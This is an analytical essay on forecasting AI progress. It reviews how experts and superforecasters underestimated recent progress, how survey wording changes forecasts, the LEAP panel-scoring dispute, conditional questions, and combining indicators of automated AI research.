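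The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys over 300 experts, 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their April and May forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026. Each group's median was between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, so the experts' median of 3.4 hours implied a doubling about every seven months, which matched the long-run trend but was slower than the trend since 2023.

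In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews forecasts from several groups, including his own. He says he often chose a number halfway between the two trends because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster one would last. The table combines results from his review with the institute's.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmarks and contests** | | |
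| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Superforecasters gave the actual outcome 2.3%, experts 8.6% | July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Median expert: 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| **Economic effects** | | |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
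| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effects yet | No large effects so far |

Some of the benchmark misses are less clear than they look. Todd also predicted a FrontierMath score of 97% in 2030, which no model could have reached before Epoch AI corrected the benchmark's flawed problems. The corrections made some of the later rise possible, but the score had already reached 40% at the end of 2025. The LiveCodeBench result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. A commenter on it notes that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers and 14% would have meant about two.

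An event with a clear criterion can still be hard to predict. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Forecasters underestimated AI revenue and use, as they had with benchmarks, but correctly predicted that GDP and employment would not change much yet. They deserve limited credit for this, because large economies rarely change quickly and "no change" is usually a safe short-term forecast. Still, the result shows that a surprisingly high benchmark score is not enough reason to raise every estimate of AI's social effects.

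A single grade for a whole scenario can hide these differences. Lifland and colleagues judged that reality had moved 70–90% as fast as their scenario AI 2027. But the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The overall grade depends on how much weight the graders give to each prediction.

### Does accuracy on benchmarks carry over?

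RAND, a policy research organization, published *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods. Language models drafted most of its text under human direction. In the review, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that nobody can have a track record on artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that matches people at most work, because it hasn't arrived. Forecasters can only build a record on other questions.

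Some evidence suggests that such a record is useful. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, describes growing evidence that forecasting skill is a stable trait, meaning that forecasters who have been accurate tend to stay accurate. The paper also studies ways of identifying skilled forecasters, using two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. But this evidence comes from questions that resolved, and mostly from geopolitics.

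A tournament that began in 2022 tested this more directly by asking 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity, of which 38 have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. We therefore can't use their accuracy to decide whether to believe the more worried forecasters or the less worried ones, though this doesn't prove that their long-term judgement is poor.

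Forecasting skill didn't fully carry over even to other questions with clear answers. Superforecasters earned their title mainly on geopolitical questions, and they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four AI benchmarks and contests, compared with 24.6% for experts. Because unexpectedly fast AI progress affected all four, this is closer to one large miss than four separate ones. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. A forecaster may therefore do well on benchmark questions mainly by trusting trend lines, which helps little on questions that don't have one.

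Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) discuss other ways to find skilled forecasters when questions take years to resolve, including intersubjective measures, which compare a person's forecasts with other people's. Such measures could favor the wrong people on AI questions, since most forecasters underestimated progress.

### Two descriptions of full automation

Small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do this for every *occupation*. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

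The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ. The group asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem harder. Some people may also have considered adoption despite instructions not to.

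The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. The 50% date for tasks was 17 years away when the researchers gave people a probability and asked for a year, but 34 years away when they gave people a year and asked for a probability. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range, such as 2048 to 2103 for full automation, instead of a single median.

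Using the same wording in each survey doesn't fully solve the problem. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, and the forecast date for occupations moved 48 years earlier. A forecaster could therefore report a modest or a dramatic change of opinion, depending on which question they chose.

### Panels as judges

One way to score forecasts about a hard-to-define outcome is to name the judge in advance. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. In LEAP, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panelists agree that an AI system meets a detailed definition. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100, and expected it in 2050 if it does. A panel's verdict depends less on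 one person's opinion, but forecasters still have to predict how the judges will vote.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows how forecasts about hard-to-define outcomes can be misreported. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected.

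The difference matters, as the pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, demonstrates with an example. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% will choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

LEAP scores answers by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 36%. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. Neither number is the expert's own probability of rapid progress.

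The institute replied that it can score a forecast about the panel, but that people in 2030 may still disagree about which scenario came true. Both sides have a point, and titotal proposes asking both questions. The direct question records what the expert believes, and the panel question tests whether the expert can predict anything others can check.

### Conditional questions

A conditional question, which asks how likely one event is if another happens first, can reveal which evidence would change people's minds. METR (2025) and the institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When they assumed that AI would outperform human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Most of the disagreement was therefore about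 whether AI would reach that level. Both groups would have learned little from high scores on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, because many participants already expected them.

This is a good argument for building longer research tests, though 18 people are too few to settle it. The question's definition of progress also still relies on a vague judgement. METR defined progress by *effective compute*, the extra computing power that developers would need to match a newer model using older methods. To decide when two models perform equally well, METR imagined a panel of experts comparing their economic value, and somebody would have to convene such a panel to score the forecasts.

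Conditional forecasts also can't be scored if the condition never occurs. And forecasters who agree on one link may disagree on the next. Even assuming that progress sped up tenfold, the experts and superforecasters disagreed strongly about how likely the speedup was to cause extreme social effects.

### Several indicators for automated research

Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of looking for one definitive measure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of automated AI research and its effects. A forecaster could combine five of them into one question: "By the end of 2028, will at least four of these be true at a leading AI company?" The thresholds below are invented, but the paper identifies most of the weaknesses listed.

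| Indicator | Counts as "yes" if | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research tests | AI alone does as well as people working with AI | Tests omit unclear goals and coordination between projects |
| Staff survey | The median researcher reports working five times as fast with AI | People misjudge time savings and stop counting tasks they no longer do |
| Researchers' time | They spend most of it directing and checking AI | Software misses thinking away from the screen, and priorities change |
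| Number of researchers | It falls by a third while research continues to grow | People may become more valuable until automation is complete |
| Computing efficiency | The computing power needed for a fixed score falls twice as fast as before | Better data or larger training runs could be the cause |

Suppose each of five indicators has a 20% chance of wrongly giving a "yes" when research is not mostly automated, and a 20% chance of wrongly giving a "no" when it is. If the errors are independent, requiring at least four "yes" results gives a false alarm 0.7% of the time and misses automation 26% of the time. Requiring at least three makes both error rates 6%.

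The errors in the five indicators probably aren't independent. Enthusiasm for a new AI tool could raise the survey answers and also make researchers spend more time directing AI, even if the research got no faster. If all five indicators always had the same error, using five would be no better than using one. The indicators also provide little evidence about whether AI chooses good research questions. Chan and colleagues suggest asking staff how much AI contributed to important decisions, but staff may understate its contribution, and a large contribution doesn't mean the decisions were good.

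Someone also has to choose the thresholds. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI publish several measures of automation but have not proposed levels at which they would limit it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners reconsider longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its research in August 2026 may not be comparable with that threshold, because "led" and "substantially automated" may not mean the same thing. A forecaster would need to choose the definition, the company and the person who checks the figures before making the forecast, because afterwards each side will have a reason to prefer different choices.
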